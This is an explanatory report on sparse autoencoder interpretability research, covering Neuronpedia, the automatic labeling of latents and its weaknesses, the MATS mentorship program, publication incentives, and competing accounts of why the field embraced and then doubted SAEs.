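A rented chip at the speed assumed for the Gemma Scope estimate would finish in about nine minutes. Handling the output is harder. At an L0 of 100, it would contain a billion active entries, which she would have to group by latent, sort, match with their passages and display readably. A newcomer could easily spend days writing the software for this.

On Neuronpedia, a researcher can look up a latent by its number. The latent's page shows the passages that activate it most, the tokens it promotes most in the model's output, how often it is active and a short label. She can enter her own text to test a guess about the latent, or increase its value and read what the model writes. She can also search for a concept to find latents whose labels have a similar meaning. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says these tools require no setup and no GPU, the kind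 of chip researchers normally need for this work.

The browser reduced the work of looking at latents much more than the work of testing them against a baseline. In the earlier example, the student who looks for a "legal contract" latent and steers with it can do her whole study on the website. The student who compares the latent with a linear probe still has to collect labeled contracts and extract activations for them. If she also wants an SAE trained on a model with random weights, she has to train it herself, which the libraries make feasible but which still takes effort.

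### Neuronpedia, from game to research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, before most researchers were using SAEs. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, based on data and code from OpenAI. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* how it grew into a role-playing game with pixel art and an item shop. Players read the texts that activated a neuron and wrote explanations, which a language model scored. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

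Lin came to think the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, with Bloom setting the direction, Neuronpedia dropped the game and turned to helping SAE researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI and other large-scale threats, funded the project for a year. That March, the site opened what it calls the world's first interpretability API, which lets other programs request its data and steer its models.

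Lin and Bloom called themselves cautiously optimistic about SAEs when they announced the change. They hoped the site would help researchers find out quickly if the method was a failure, for example by benchmarking it against other techniques. They later added data from AxBench, a Stanford project that found simple baselines better than SAEs at steering, and let users search its alternatives to SAE latents.

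Neuronpedia released its code on March 31, 2025, after Lin had put most other major changes on hold for two months. Until then, every new collaboration had to wait for the site's own engineers. Now a research group could run a private copy with its own model and SAEs, or add a function to the public site. The accompanying data covered 11 models, with more than 60 million latents and similar items and more than 50 million explanations. Language models must have written nearly all of the explanations, since the game had produced only about one in 5,000.

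In June 2025, Neuronpedia began offering attribution graphs, which Anthropic had introduced that year to show the chain of latents leading to a model's next token. Anyone could type in a prompt and get a graph within seconds. The first model available was Gemma 2 2B, and its graphs used the MLP transcoders that Google had released in 2024 as part of Gemma Scope.

Neuronpedia expanded well beyond SAEs in 2026. In January it added the Assistant Axis, which tracks how far a chat model drifts from its usual persona. In May it added natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions. A browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the units that make up attention blocks, followed in June. In July it added the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents at each token. All four came from Anthropic or its fellowship program. Most of the 35 or so releases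 on the site's home page in October 2026 are still SAEs, transcoders or studies based on them, including new SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

In August, Neuronpedia also released the software that runs its models. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports checking the software's output against other interpretability software on more than 50 models and finding several cases in which the other software was wrong. Researchers who relied on the incorrect outputs could have mistaken a software error for a fact about the model.

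Neuronpedia's range of funders has also grown. Its October 2026 list includes Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic, which is also a major source of the methods the site features. Neuronpedia is part of the nonprofit project Decode Research, which also develops SAELens. A newcomer who uses both tools therefore depends on one small organization for loading SAEs and for looking up what their latents mean.

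### How a language model labels a latent

A feature label is a short description of a latent, such as "cities". Neuronpedia has too many latents for people to label by hand, so software usually generates the labels. It runs text through the language model and the SAE and saves passages on which the latent is active. It then marks the active tokens and asks another language model what they have in common. To test the label, a language model uses it to predict where the latent will be active in passages the model has not seen, and the software compares these predictions with the real activations.

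Researchers at OpenAI introduced the original scoring method, simulation, for neurons in 2023. The scoring model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In July 2024, EleutherAI described two cheaper methods. In detection, the scoring model predicts which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Simulation cost about 38 times as much for the same number of passages.

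EleutherAI estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with the cheaper methods would cost $1,300 using an open Llama model or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Writing the labels without scoring them cost between $160 and $3,400 per million latents, depending on the model. At those prices, labeling an SAE with 16,384 latents cost between $3 and $56, which a student could afford, unlike the cost of training one.

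EleutherAI also reports that labels written by language models resembled those written by people, but the comparison was small. One team member labeled 35 latents, while the models labeled 350.

What a detection score means depends on which passages the scoring model sees. EleutherAI's test for each latent used 50 passages that activated it, taken evenly from weak to strong activations, and 20 random passages that did not. The score was balanced accuracy:

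balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages identified + share of inactive passages identified)

Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Of the 50 active passages, 30 contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it matches all 50. The 20 random passages probably don't contain "stop", so the label correctly excludes them too and scores 100 percent. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. It matches 30 of the 50 active passages and correctly excludes all 20 inactive ones, for a score of 80 percent.

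Replacing the random passages with 20 that contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop", lowers the broad label's score to 50 percent, no better than guessing, because it gets all 20 wrong. The narrow label still scores 80 percent, so the ranking of the two labels reverses even though neither the latent nor the labels have changed.

EleutherAI's team knew that random passages made the test too easy. Its delphi library can now search for inactive passages that resemble the active ones, and can also show them to the model that writes the label. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, its version of fuzzing uses inactive passages with randomly marked tokens. A label can score high on that version even if it is much too broad.

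### What a label can miss

Many labels describe only a latent's strongest activations. EleutherAI found that labels for GPT-2 latents did worse when the labeling model had seen only the top passages than when it had seen a sample of all active ones. For example, a labeling model that saw only the top 20 passages for the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied would probably write "Arabic script" and miss the 19 percent of active tokens that were something else, because the latent was mostly weakly active on those.

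Human checks can have the same gap. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations of labels typically use only the inputs with the highest activations, and that this makes the results unreliable. If a latent responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another, a label that describes only the first would pass.

The text that activates a latent may also reveal little about its effect on the model's output. EleutherAI examined one latent in a Pythia model that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, with no pattern that the labeling model could find. The tokens that this latent promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself". Its role became clear only when the labeling model was given those tokens. A scoring test based on activating passages would still reject the correct label, "promotes feminine pronouns", because the label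 doesn't predict which punctuation marks activate the latent.

The list of promoted tokens comes from multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the language model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. This is quick, but it skips the layers between the latent and the output, which may change the effect considerably when the latent is in an early layer.

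In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a new labeling method. In addition to the activating text, the labeling model now receives the tokens that a latent promotes and the tokens that come right after its strongest activations (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The new method changed one latent's label from "citation numbers" to "say 8" because the next token was always "8".

The evidence for that label is a correlation, although the wording suggests a cause. Lin notes that the tokens this latent promoted were unrelated to the number 8. The latent may raise the chance of an "8" through later layers, or it may only be active where an "8" happens to follow. To find out, a researcher would have to change the latent's value and see what the model writes. Lin also warns that the new method could miss patterns that span longer texts, although he had not found an example.

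EleutherAI had already built a test of this kind, called intervention scoring, in 2024. Researchers change a latent and judge whether its effect on the output is interpretable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the full labeling system and reports that intervention scoring explained some latents that the other scoring methods missed. However, most labels that users see are still based on the text that activates a latent, and later experiments showed that these labels can mislead people choosing latents for steering.

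### How many people use the tools

Downloads of SAELens have risen steeply. The *sae-lens* page on Ecosyste.ms, a software package index, lists 2,577 downloads in one month in mid-2024, about two months after the first release. Around April 2025 the monthly figure was 16,800. By May 1, 2026, DepScope's *sae-lens* page listed 18,241 downloads in a week, nearly five times the rate of a year earlier.

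These figures are a better guide to growth than to the number of users. According to PyPI Stats, which publishes download counts for Python software, some organizations automatically copy the whole package index, and downloads jump whenever a project releases a new version. SAELens went from 132 versions to 239 between the last two counts, or about two new versions a week. Automated tests and rented machines that reinstall the package for each session also add to the total.

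Download counts can be misleading. Around April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 194 monthly downloads for dictionary_learning and 87 times as many for SAELens, but their GitHub bookmarks were much closer, at 253 and 313. One likely reason for the gap in downloads is that dictionary_learning had been available as an installable package for only two months, and earlier users had copied the code from GitHub, which these counts leave out.

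Neuronpedia's own numbers should be read with similar care. In June 2025, Lin reported a record 100,000 API calls in one day and said that users had made almost 5,000 attribution graphs. The graphs are the better sign of human interest, since each one normally starts with somebody's prompt. The API record could come from very few people, because a single script that looked up every latent in one of Gemma Scope's wider SAEs for the 9B model would make 131,072 calls.

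## Mentorship programs and places to publish

Download counts don't show who used the free SAEs or what they did with them. It is easier to follow the newcomers who did interpretability projects at MATS, the program where Joseph Bloom started the SAELens library. Their mentors, deadlines and need for publications may all have influenced how they used the tools.

### How MATS works

MATS pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced researchers for a few months. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors in the program's fifth round. About 15 percent of the 429 applicants got in. Mentors set their own entry tasks, and their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. Scholars could get a stipend of $4,800 a month, and MATS provided office space, housing and money for computing.

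The research phase lasted ten weeks. Scholars submitted a research plan halfway through and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that scholars generally felt far from publishable results at that point. Many continued their work in an extension of several months. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for an extension that spring, based on their mentors' endorsements, research plans and whether they had found outside funding.

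For the summer of 2026, MATS offered a 12-week program with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. According to the earlier estimates, that computing budget would pay for about a dozen wide SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but at most 6 percent of the computing used for Gemma Scope. Scholars who need SAEs for every layer of a model that size therefore still depend on released suites.

MATS staff have said they care more about training researchers than about the papers scholars write during the program, and that some mentors tell scholars to change direction often instead of aiming for a finished result. But according to MATS, 75 percent of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field at the end of the summer 2023 program, and the figure was over 60 percent the following winter.

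### Who chooses the project

Mentors strongly influence what scholars study. Rocket and colleagues found that mentors most often shaped a scholar's project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. The streams in MATS's *Autumn 2026* program vary in the same way. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects and scholars have about a week to try them before stating their preferences. In some other streams, mentors set the direction.

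In the summer of 2023, a fifth of final projects at MATS were in mechanistic interpretability. The next winter, 52 percent of final talks were about interpretability, a broader category. MATS thought that was too much and planned to reduce it. Its staff knew that a program with about 60 scholars could unintentionally steer the whole field, which they estimated had about 500 technical researchers.

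Gemma Scope and Llama Scope can't explain the large share of interpretability talks at the MATS program that ended in March 2024, because both suites came out later that year. The choice of mentors is a more likely cause, and MATS has said that this choice depends partly on its funders' preferences.

### Neel Nanda's stream

Neel Nanda runs the Google DeepMind team that released Gemma Scope, and he has mentored at MATS since before the suite existed. He says in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, a call for applications due in August 2025, that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers.

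Applicants to Nanda's stream spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 join a paid five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects have 12 weeks in person to write a paper in pairs, and Nanda gives each pair an hour and a half of his time each week. He tells applicants that the typical scholar publishes at least one paper as co-first author at a top machine-learning conference. Applicants don't need much experience. Five of his eight scholars in one 2025 round had done little or no mechanistic interpretability before.

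Nanda's advice on SAEs has changed. His training phase in late 2023 included lectures on SAEs, a reading group on *Towards Monosemanticity*, and a discussion of whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. In early 2025, he wrote in *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* that SAE projects had been his main interest in previous rounds, but that he now thought SAEs were unlikely to be a "silver bullet". He asked for projects that address the fundamental problems with SAEs, and for projects that try to make SAEs practically useful or show that they aren't, with rigorous comparisons to baselines. He also suggested trying the Llama Scope SAEs on a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 8B.

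Applications for that round closed on February 28, 2025, so Nanda was inviting adversarial studies before his team announced in March that it was stepping back from SAE research. By August he was advising applicants more bluntly to "start by doing the obvious thing". He called SAEs a useful tool but warned that it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do as well or better.

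### SAE work with links to MATS

Several people who helped develop the method took part in MATS. One 2023 participant remembers Hoagy Cunningham working on SAEs there that year, shortly before he and his colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bloom was a scholar in Nanda's stream. Arthur Conmy, another of Nanda's former scholars, later worked for him at Google DeepMind, where he co-wrote the papers on gated SAEs and Gemma Scope 2.

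The program also created demand for free SAEs. McGrath's 2024 funding proposal, *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, asked donors for $10,000 to find good training settings and release SAEs, starting with a set for GPT-2 small intended for MATS scholars. Nanda gave $4,000 and wrote that he expected the work to benefit his scholars and the rest of the field. He was reluctant to give more, partly because Google DeepMind hoped to release its own SAEs.

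MATS also produced one of the best-known critical studies of SAEs. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels led *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in Nanda's stream and found that SAEs did not consistently beat baselines in classification. They ran their main experiments on Gemma Scope, so the suite made it easier to test SAEs as well as to apply them. Engels was more experienced than a typical newcomer, and Nanda names him as an example of a scholar who already had several strong interpretability papers.

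In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin found serious faults in two widely used measures of SAE quality. He lists MATS as an affiliation, along with University College London and Decode Research, the organization behind SAELens. His study is adversarial toward the benchmarks, but he wants better ones so that researchers can build better SAEs.

These examples show that MATS supported both kinds of work, but they don't show the proportion of each. MATS counts more than 150 papers by its scholars, and Nanda counts more than 30 from his stream, but both totals include papers unrelated to SAEs.

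### How deadlines and free tools could affect the choice

The schedule could favor some projects over others even if no mentor intends it. This is an inference from the program's format and the earlier cost estimates, and nobody has tested it.

Scholars have the least time before they get a place. Nanda's application task takes at most 20 hours and his sprint lasts two weeks, while producing one wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes about 525 chip-hours in total, or 22 days on a single chip. A scholar could use a smaller model or rent more chips, but downloading an SAE takes minutes. In the winter of 2023-24, the pairs Nanda accepted continued their sprint projects in the research phase, so a topic they chose to fit a two-week deadline could become the topic of their paper.

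A confirmatory project is also more certain to yield something to present. Suppose a scholar searches for a latent that steers the model in a striking way, and each latent she tries has a 10 percent chance of working. If the chances are independent and she tries 30, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

Comparing an SAE with a linear probe on a fixed set of tasks leaves a researcher less room to find a favorable result. If the SAE does worse, she can't keep trying new tasks until it does better without invalidating the comparison.

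However, the same schedule suits some adversarial projects. A pair that downloads its SAEs can use the saved weeks to build strong baselines, and if enough people already care about the question, either answer is enough for a paper. Adversarial work that needs new SAEs, as some random controls do, is the most likely to suffer. So free tools could push scholars toward whatever they can do with existing SAEs, which includes studies of both kinds.

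### What scholars and mentors say

Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising early results misled them several times before stronger baselines erased the SAEs' apparent advantage. They found this discouraging, but eventually decided that a rigorous negative result was still an important contribution.

They also give some direct evidence that free tools make SAEs more attractive. They used SAE latents to find mistakes and misleading patterns in datasets. They later got similar results with baseline methods, but the work was considerably easier with SAEs because of existing tools such as Neuronpedia. A researcher with little time could reasonably choose SAEs for that reason, without believing that they find anything a simpler method would miss.

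Nanda's account suggests a simpler explanation, that his scholars studied SAEs because he was looking for SAE projects. The two explanations are hard to separate because Nanda led the team that released Gemma Scope, wanted free SAEs for his scholars and helped them choose their topics. Neither he nor Kantamneni and Engels say that the availability of a suite determined a project's topic.

Before SAEs became popular, one reader discussing MATS's summer 2023 report feared that the program's incentives favored projects with clear feedback and easily understood results over more speculative ones. MATS replied that projects that often "touch reality" usually have the highest expected value, and that it also supported speculative work. The exchange was about evaluations and mechanistic interpretability in general, so it is weak evidence about whether scholars avoided testing SAEs.

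### Where results appear

The most prestigious places to publish are the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where peer review usually takes months. Workshops at these conferences accept shorter or less finished papers. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), an ICML workshop paper, reported a favorable result for SAEs on one narrow language task. At a NeurIPS workshop that December, Nanda's invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), assessed the evidence for the method and its biggest problems.

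Much interpretability research appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites where researchers can post without peer review. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and found that 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common type, at 45 percent. Only 72 alumni responded, or 46 percent of those eligible, and people with publications may have been more willing to answer. The respondents had also attended before the large autoencoder suites came out.

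Researchers can share results quickly and frankly in a forum post. In its 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked readers to treat the results like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The team had tried to replicate ghost grads, an Anthropic technique for reviving dead latents. It worked less well than resetting those latents until the team made a change, after which it worked about as well.

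The team described the update as work that didn't yet meet its standard for a paper, including promising first steps, replications and negative results, and hoped to turn the more promising pieces into papers later. In the same post, it announced a forthcoming paper on an improved SAE design. Prioritizing the most promising work is a sensible use of limited time, but it means that improvements are more likely than failed replications to be written up for a journal or conference.

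### Two findings that never became papers of their own

The team made a similar decision in March 2025, when it reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues posted this and several related results on the forums because they did not consider them "a good fit for turning into a paper". The post collects loosely connected pieces and still has "TODO" notes where links should be, so preparing it for a conference would have taken more work.

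DeepMind's unfavorable result probably didn't rule out a paper by itself, because that same year ICML accepted *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which reached a similar conclusion. A LessWrong moderator curated DeepMind's post, partly because it reported negative results and explained how they had changed the team's plans. Researchers who follow the forums very likely saw it, but those who rely on conference proceedings may not have.

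The second case came to light in a comment under that post. A participant in the 2023 MATS program wrote that the field had long underrated baselines, and that his group's results on them should have received more attention. The group had compared simple ways of finding a direction for a concept in a model's activations. The method that worked best, for both classification and steering, was to subtract one average from another:

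direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

This takes almost no compute once the activations are available. By his account, linear probes were great for classification but mostly relied on misleading patterns in the data, and steering the model along their directions didn't work. He recalls that the results appeared only as one figure in *Representation Engineering* (2023), a much larger paper on understanding and controlling language models, and now thinks they might have deserved their own paper.

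However, the group had also written up the results in a forum post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, and shared its code. The group never tested SAEs because they were only just becoming known, so the findings did not reflect badly on them. The case is better evidence that a useful but unglamorous comparison can get little attention, though it rests on one person's recollection. If the comparison had been better known, researchers who began steering with SAEs in 2024 would have had an obvious baseline to try first.

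### Reviewers and negative results

Figures on how machine-learning reviewers treat negative results are hard to find. Measuring bias would require comparing acceptance rates for positive and negative papers of similar quality, including rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere. The acceptance of one negative SAE paper at ICML shows that reviewers sometimes accept such papers, but not how often they reject them.

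Even fair reviewers cannot correct for which results researchers choose to submit. Suppose 100 SAE projects have favorable results and 100 equally good ones have unfavorable results. Researchers submit 80 of the first group and 40 of the second, and reviewers accept a quarter of the submissions from each. The conference then publishes 20 favorable papers and 10 unfavorable ones, although the projects were evenly split. The March 2025 results are a real example of work that researchers never submitted for review.

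## Three accounts of what easy access did to the research

Interpretability researchers converged on SAEs in 2024, and many pulled back in 2025. There are three main accounts of the part free SAEs played in this. On the incentive account, SAEs became so easy to use and write papers about that people applied and refined them instead of testing them. On the openness account, the weaknesses of SAEs were found because the releases let people outside the companies run tests. On the prestige account, access mattered little, because researchers followed a few admired laboratories and individuals into SAEs and later out of them.

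All three accounts could be partly true, but they suggest different lessons for the next method. If the openness account is right, companies should release more. If the incentive account is right, a release should come with money and materials for testing. If the prestige account is right, neither step would help much unless researchers also changed whose results they pay attention to.

### Easy projects and small improvements

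Several people have described parts of the incentive account, but the claim that free SAEs caused the pattern is an inference from those parts.

A common explanation for interpretability's popularity within AI safety is that researchers can define a project narrowly and find out quickly whether it is working, which is rarely possible with other safety problems. Critics compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Both points are about interpretability in general, but a free suite of SAEs plausibly adds to the appeal, because a researcher who can download an SAE and read its latents in a browser gets feedback within minutes.

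Another part is the steady supply of small improvements. Every SAE design trades sparsity against reconstruction, so a researcher can plot reconstruction error at each sparsity level (L0) and try to lower the curve. A design that does better on one measure without doing worse on the other is a Pareto improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues claim one for gated SAEs, and Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU SAEs for their slight Pareto improvement over the alternatives.

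Researchers relied on such curves partly because they had little else to measure. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* (April 2024) that they had no gold-standard measure of an SAE's quality but found the training loss a useful proxy. A lower loss did not necessarily mean that the latents were easier to understand. Lieberum and colleagues reproduce a comparison of gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Human raters found the latents of all three designs about equally interpretable, and labels written by a language model predicted their activations about equally well.

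In March 2025, Smith and colleagues asked for much less "hill-climbing" (repeated small changes that raise a score) on this trade-off and more work on the limitations that hold SAEs back in practical tasks. They also speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs. This fits the incentive account's description of the research but not its explanation, since they did not blame open releases or low costs. They thought the large investment had made most sense while people hoped that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, which now seemed less likely.

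Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had criticized the style of SAE research ten months earlier in *EIS XIII* (2024), a response to *Scaling Monosemanticity* written the day Anthropic published it. He praised the paper's experiments but objected that it relied on cherry-picked examples and "streetlight demos", and did not show that SAEs could compete with other methods on practical tasks.

Casper had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks before, each with a probability. By his count, three came true. He scored the paper by adding up, for each prediction, 1 if it came true or 0 if it did not, minus the probability he had given it:

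score = 3 − (sum of the ten probabilities) = −0.74

His probabilities added up to 3.74 expected achievements, and the paper fell short of that by less than one. His more serious complaint was about which achievements were missing, including finding and removing a harmful behavior as well as competing methods could. He did not think SAE research was misguided, and he pointed to work by Marks and others as a better example of it.

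Sharkey and colleagues made a broader version of the criticism in their review, published in a journal in September 2025. They write that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that few test their methods on tasks that weren't chosen to suit those methods. They warn that showing a method is useful without showing that it is competitive can favor methods that work only on simple tasks under ideal conditions. They say validation is lacking partly because it takes time and mental effort.

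That last point gives the incentive account its most plausible mechanism. Free SAEs and automatic labels made it much easier to produce a hypothesis about what a latent means, but they helped less with checking one. If only the first step gets easier, the number of unchecked hypotheses should grow. Sharkey and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about open releases. Their review also synthesizes the views of 29 authors, including Casper, Nanda and Bloom, who do not necessarily agree with all of it.

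The incentive account does not fit the order of events well. Casper was criticizing a wealthy company's study of a model that outsiders could not examine, so researchers were already writing papers around striking demonstrations before the large free suites existed. Companies also produced the best-known design improvements. Google DeepMind developed gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and OpenAI applied TopK to language models. Anyone who invents a new design has to train new SAEs, so a downloaded one is useful mainly for comparison. The incentive account is more convincing for studies that apply existing SAEs, such as by finding latents for a topic and steering with them, because a free suite makes those studies easiest.

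### Outside tests of company methods

Lieberum and colleagues stated the purpose behind the openness account most clearly when they released Gemma Scope. They called SAEs an immature technique and said that several problems, "especially validating or red-teaming SAEs", needed solving before people could put SAEs to practical use. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for ways something fails. They also noted that some leading work used proprietary models, which made it harder for other researchers to build on.

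In June 2024, the most discussed SAEs were for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A skeptic could question Anthropic's choice of examples, as Casper did, but could not train a linear probe on the same activations to see whether it did better than the SAE. One reader of *EIS XIII* noted that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the one that showed how SAEs behave on a very large model.

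Other checks on company research were also weak. Casper wrote that peer review normally catches overstated claims but that Anthropic did not take part in it. Sharkey and colleagues note that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. Releasing the SAEs may therefore be the best protection against error, because critics can then run their own experiments without anyone's permission.

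Critical studies followed the release of Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues say that negative results from three outside projects helped change their minds. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on classification, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and Wu and colleagues on steering, in a project called AxBench. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who helped create AxBench, says the group did so in a few months on a shoestring budget. AxBench tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, which the group could not have trained on that budget.

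The claim that the releases caused these studies is still an inference. Without them, a determined critic could have trained a few SAEs on a small model, though defenders could then have blamed the result on the model's size or on poor training.

Some tests did not depend on a release. In April 2024, three months before Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* compared SAE latents with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers derive from example texts. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda used SAEs for GPT-2 XL, a larger model than GPT-2 small. They found a single latent for anger that improved on an existing anger vector, but their results for a wedding vector were mixed. Smith and colleagues also ran their harmful-request tests inside the company that had made the SAEs.

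Companies can therefore test their own methods and publish unfavorable results. The openness account is strongest as a claim that releases make testing more independent and varied, since people with no stake in a method can test it on tasks its makers did not choose.

### Potts on prestige and convergence

Potts gives the fullest version of the prestige account. On August 5, 2024, he wrote on Twitter that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me". He argued that SAEs had no record of successes that justified focusing on them to the exclusion of other methods. Writing informally in 2026, he dates the period when people equated interpretability with SAEs from May 23, 2024, to March 26, 2025. He often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach, which he compares to discussing carpentry with people who use the word to mean hammers.

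Potts sees Golden Gate Claude as the turning point. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude in which it had strongly increased a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the model kept bringing up the bridge. Potts says this demonstration led the whole field to commit to SAEs. He calls the reaction irrational because the work had not compared SAEs with strong baselines, such as asking the model to talk about the bridge.

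He thinks experiments did not justify the commitment and theory could not have done so either. Sparsity makes latents look more interpretable but makes the reconstruction less faithful to the model. Even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would not show which latents are the true ones. Given these doubts, he argues, a rational field would have spread its effort over several methods.

Potts also says that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticize the method. Attitudes then changed abruptly and, in his view, went too far in the other direction. He thinks SAEs were pushed into decline by Google DeepMind's post in March 2025 and a second one led by Nanda that December. The December post proposed a more pragmatic approach to interpretability, and he regrets that it also made people around him more skeptical of the whole field.

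Finally, he argues that SAEs were never cheap. He estimates the cost of reproducing Gemma Scope and points out that for the price of one large SAE, a researcher could train thousands or even millions of small supervised models. By the earlier parameter counts, one wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B is about the size of 260,000 linear probes.

Defenders of SAEs would answer that each of those probes needs labeled examples, which nobody can prepare for a concept they haven't thought of. Potts doubts that SAEs reliably find such concepts. An SAE's dictionary has a fixed size, and nobody has shown that it will contain the most important concepts in the model. If a concept is missing, the language model may lack it or the SAE may have failed to learn it. To find out which, a researcher using SAEs has to change the training setup and train again.

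This argument also bears on why researchers chose SAEs. If they had simply wanted to save resources, they could have used linear probes or subtracted one average activation from another, since both methods had always required less. But Potts is counting the resources needed to train an SAE. A student who downloaded one needed almost none of them, and Neuronpedia had already done much of the work of making its latents readable. His point is stronger for a researcher who needs an SAE that nobody has released.

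A second version of the prestige account appears in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post apparently by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the open-problems review's 29 authors. It attributes much of SAEs' popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the many enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. It also mentions Golden Gate Claude and treats Google DeepMind's March 2025 post as the point when opinion turned.

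The blog post's author says SAEs had not helped at all in his own research, but he considers them the best attempt so far at breaking a model's activations into concepts. People now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else, which he thinks is an overcorrection. His opinion of SAEs is quite different from Potts's, but both describe a sudden rise and a sudden fall.

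The dates support part of the prestige account. The period Potts describes began ten weeks before Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, and he posted his warning five days after the announcement. Gemma Scope can't have caused a convergence already under way, although earlier free tools such as SAELens and the SAEs for GPT-2 small may have contributed. Golden Gate Claude is also an unusually clear case of prestige without access, since millions of people could hear about it but no outside researcher could download the SAE behind it.

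There are also reasons to be cautious about Potts's account. It rests largely on his own memory of the field's mood, and he has a stake in the question. He is a creator of AxBench and a developer of distributed alignment search, a rival method that finds directions by swapping parts of a model's activations between inputs. The word "insider" is also broad. Kantamneni and Engels did their critical study in Nanda's MATS stream, so the people who tested SAEs and the people who had promoted them were sometimes the same or worked closely together.

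Nanda's double role, as head of the Gemma Scope team and as a mentor, also makes it hard to separate prestige from access.

### What each kind of test needs

The incentive and openness accounts make opposite claims about how free SAEs affected testing, but both can be right because different tests of SAEs require different things.

Comparing an SAE with a linear probe takes a released SAE, labeled examples and enough computing power to run the language model. A steering comparison needs a way to choose latents, usually by their labels, and a way to score the model's output. In the fair version Casper described, researchers would fix a list of changes they wanted to make to the model's behavior before trying to make them with SAEs and with other methods. This prevents them from choosing changes that happen to suit the latents they have found.

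Casper also noted that SAEs are hard to compare fairly with other methods because they require so much computation before their first use. A release makes this problem easier to overlook. Researchers who download an SAE may use about as much compute as they would for a probe, although someone else used far more to train it. Users deciding what to try next are right to count only their own compute, but a laboratory deciding whether to train another suite should include the compute needed for training.

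An unfavorable result for a released SAE can also be ambiguous. Smith and colleagues were disappointed by their first results and worried that the comparison was unfair, because the Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on replies from a chat model. They trained new SAEs on chat data and also continued training the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, so they used the second, which took less compute. An outside group could do the same with the released files. The release therefore made it easier to answer the objection as well as to run the original test, though answering it still took additional training.

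Potts explains that random controls matter for any powerful method because large networks have so many internal numbers that a method with enough freedom will almost certainly find directions that correlate with almost any target, even in a random network. His group has compared its own method with random baselines since its earliest work on the method. For SAEs, one such control uses a language model with random weights. Running it requires more than an ordinary suite, because the suite's SAEs all come from trained language models.

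The earlier cost estimates give a rough price. Training one wide SAE for a randomized Gemma 2 9B would take the same 525 chip-hours as for the real model, or about $630 to $1,050. For the residual stream at all 42 layers, a team could run the model over the text once and train all the SAEs from the same activations:

400 + 42 × 125 = 5,650 chip-hours ≈ $6,800 to $11,300

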